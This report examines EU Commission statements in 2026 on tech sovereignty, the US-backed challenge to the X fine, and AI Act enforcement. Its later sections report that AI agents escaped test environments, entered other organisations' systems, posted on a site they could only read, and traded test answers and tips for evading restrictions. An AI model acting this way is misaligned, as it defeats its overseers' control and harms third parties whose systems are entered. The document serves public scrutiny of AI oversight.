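The Commission presented the package on 3 June, a week later than planned. It includes a second Chips Act to increase European semiconductor production and a Cloud and AI Development Act, with a goal of tripling data centre capacity within five to seven years. Virkkunen said Europe wanted to avoid "risky dependencies" on a single company or country, according to ABC News' *European Union launches tech sovereignty initiative to boost chips, cloud and AI* (2026). According to the same report, part of the urgency came from American sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after which Microsoft cancelled the prosecutor's email account.

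Regnier's statement that "it's not about the United States" is difficult to accept in full. According to Commission figures in Tech Policy Press' *EU unveils sweeping tech sovereignty push balancing autonomy with openness*, US companies control more than 70% of the EU cloud market, so any serious attempt to reduce dependence in that market would affect them most. The statement is easier to defend if he meant that the aim was European capacity rather than punishment. The cloud proposal would keep most of the market open to "like-minded partners", and Regnier said in August 2025 that the EU would keep buying advanced American chips because it did not make enough of its own.

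AmCham EU, which lobbies for American companies in Brussels, accepted in *Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) that worries about overdependence were legitimate but said the package's cloud proposal would create legal uncertainty. Verdi, Colville and Wierzbicka, in *Exit Strategy*, wanted a more ambitious package and stronger guarantees that it would not benefit the dominant foreign companies. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposals before they become law.

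### The US government joins X's court case

In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct the breaches found in the December 2025 decision, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X was also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and on 24 September the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X in that case.

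Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, accused the Commission of trying "to reach American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction". This was a new argument, about the EU's legal authority rather than speech. The Commission's basic answer is Regnier's August 2025 statement that the DSA covers any company operating in the EU.

On 25 September Regnier told reporters that making laws to protect its citizens was the EU's "sovereign right", the phrase Pinho had used after Trump's tariff threat a year earlier. He said the Commission had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine in court. Asked whether Washington had given notice of its move, he replied, "We do not need to be informed about anything."

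He also predicted that the case would not damage trade talks, saying "nothing will change because of a DSA case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). That was optimistic, given that Trump had already threatened tariffs over digital regulation.

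## Statements on AI incidents and enforcement in 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. In the weeks before that date, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, programs that work without a person guiding each step, had broken into other organisations' systems. Regnier had described the Commission's powers in the spring, before they took effect, and in September he explained how it might use them.

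### The AI Office's new powers

The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If a company ignores a request for information, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine only if it fails to answer that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

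The extra duties for the most advanced models concern "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, and loss of control among these risks.

The Commission planned to start with talks rather than the harshest of these tools. Since 2025, the AI Office had held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. On its help desk website, the Commission wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" and still called these talks "a first tool of choice".

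The unit responsible is small, with 36 people in late July according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Virkkunen had given Parliament a slightly higher figure in June, saying that over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff worked in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent experts advises them. In April, Politico reported that officials inside the AI Office thought it had too few staff and too little authority to handle a major crisis.

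### Access to Anthropic's Mythos model

From April 2026, reporters repeatedly asked Regnier about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model designed to find flaws in computer code. Some security experts feared it would help attackers as well as defenders, and Anthropic had not made it available in the EU.

Regnier's first answers were cautious. He said the Commission had received "certain information" and was "reaching out to the platform, to Anthropic", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. On 17 April he said that Anthropic had signed the code of practice for general-purpose models and that the code included "an obligation to assess and mitigate risks", RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* reported. He had little room to go further, because the code is voluntary and the Commission could not yet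 enforce the law behind it.

Pressure on Anthropic increased in May. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model for finding security flaws, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because of the short notice. Regnier then said that once the AI Office's powers started in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* contrasts this with the more measured tone of officials at a parliamentary hearing that month. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, said there that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August and that talks had not yet produced access.

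Anthropic later offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. On 1 June, Regnier confirmed "several productive meetings with Anthropic" and welcomed "the latest developments on potential future access", Reuters (2026) reported. "Let's not forget that Mythos is not one off," he said, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. He called the arrival of such models "a shared challenge" and said the Commission was discussing it with partners, including the United States.

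According to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 July that Anthropic's offer had not led to access, following a US government export ban. The ban exposed a weakness in what Regnier had said in May. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access from a company, but it does not bind the US government, and a company under orders from both might have to break one law to obey the other.

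### The summer's incidents

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

The Commission's first reported reaction to both disclosures came from unnamed officials cited in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a Reuters report published by ARY News. They said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before going public, and one added that the Commission would consider whether a more formal follow-up was necessary. These remarks are sometimes the closest thing to a Commission statement on the Hugging Face breach, but nothing supports attributing them to Regnier.

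Regnier made his own statements on the agents in September, after a third case. Reuters reported on 4 September that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers that visitors can edit, in May. The agents had permission to read the site but not to post, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). They posted about 18,000 messages anyway, trading answers to test questions and tips for getting around their restrictions. The news agencies reported thousands of agents, while Euractiv's *Quand les agents d'OpenAI prennent le contrôle de votre site web* reported hundreds. The site's owner told Euractiv it felt like an old-fashioned attack by internet trolls.

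### The statement of 7 September

*EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, quotes Regnier as telling reporters on Monday 7 September that the Commission was "fully aware of the incident". "We have seen many losses of control recently," he said. "We take this extremely seriously, and we're monitoring the situation closely." The Brussels Times, citing the Belgian agency Belga, quotes him as saying it was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost", which is probably a translation of the same remark. He also noted that the Commission had had new powers over AI providers since August.

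Regnier said only "We're looking into it" and that the Commission was in very close contact with OpenAI. He did not announce a formal procedure. Both outlets used stronger words in their headlines. The Brussels Times wrote that the EU had launched an investigation, and AFP wrote that it was "probing" the takeover.

Regnier's claim that "we have indeed received an incident report" is in doubt. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), from the Spanish agency EFE, also reported that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the incident involving the German website.

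Three agencies reported Regnier's claim in much the same way, so they are unlikely to have misheard him. He may have been referring to the Hugging Face report, or OpenAI may have sent something about the website that did not count as a formal report under the Act. Whether OpenAI formally reported the website takeover matters because the Act obliges providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. A report would mean OpenAI thought regulators should know about the takeover. If it filed none, the regulator may have learned of the incident no earlier than the public, which learned of it from Reuters.

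The law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI was interpreting its reporting duty narrowly. An unnamed Commission spokesperson told the outlet that OpenAI had not formally reported another case, in which outside researchers said its agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

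### "High time" to get models under control

Regnier was much blunter at the midday briefing on 11 September. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and to get their advanced models under control. When a reporter asked whether the AI Act provided any way to deal with this, he answered that it was "fully enforced" and "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He said the Commission could evaluate models and demand that companies reduce risks, and that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

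Cornelißen (2026), who quotes these remarks from AFP in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, called a recall the Act's most severe measure and considered it new for the Commission to raise it publicly in connection with specific incidents. The headline's claim that the EU is threatening a recall goes further than the quotation, in which Regnier was answering a question about what the law allows. As in his January remarks on Grok, he used strong language but announced no action.

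Regnier's phrase "fully enforced" was also an exaggeration. The EU had postponed the high-risk rules, so they were not in force, and the Commission had not yet publicly opened a formal case against a provider of a general-purpose model. His point holds if he meant that the Commission could now enforce the rules for such models.

### The requests for information

By the time Regnier spoke, the AI Office had already taken its first formal step by requesting information from AI companies. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers and so was in a good position to know, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen confirmed the timing on 26 August, when she told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. By 1 September the requests had gone to dozens of companies,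 according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). However, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests in October.

The first requests therefore date from 24 August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked them to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, but the two companies may have received theirs later than other providers, or received a further one. Virkkunen said in August that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office wrote to the two companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

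Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data.

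On 9 October the European Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen told the panel the questions on security covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin five days later, she said the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. She did not name OpenAI or Anthropic.

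### Whether the Act covers models in testing

In his reported answers in September, Regnier did not address the Act's exemption for research and testing that a developer carries out before putting a model on the market. The exemption could decide the outcome because the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three intrusions all happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that this puts them outside the AI Office's authority.

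Stanciuc relayed a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This view has some support in the Act, because a few of the Act's duties begin before a model's release. For example, a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. But a duty to notify is much narrower than a duty to keep a model contained during tests, and inferring the second from the first would be a stretch.

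Much probably depends on whether the models involved were already on sale in the EU. A company would struggle to describe further tests of a model it was already selling there as pre-market work. Stan described one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach as the company's flagship. In September, the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen, who cited heise.

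The dates are awkward for the Commission too. These incidents all took place before its enforcement powers began.

### Reported plans for formal investigations

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, Stanciuc wrote. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

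An unnamed spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. The "investigation" that headlines reported in September and October was therefore still a preliminary inquiry in early December, almost three months after Regnier raised the possibility of recalling a model.
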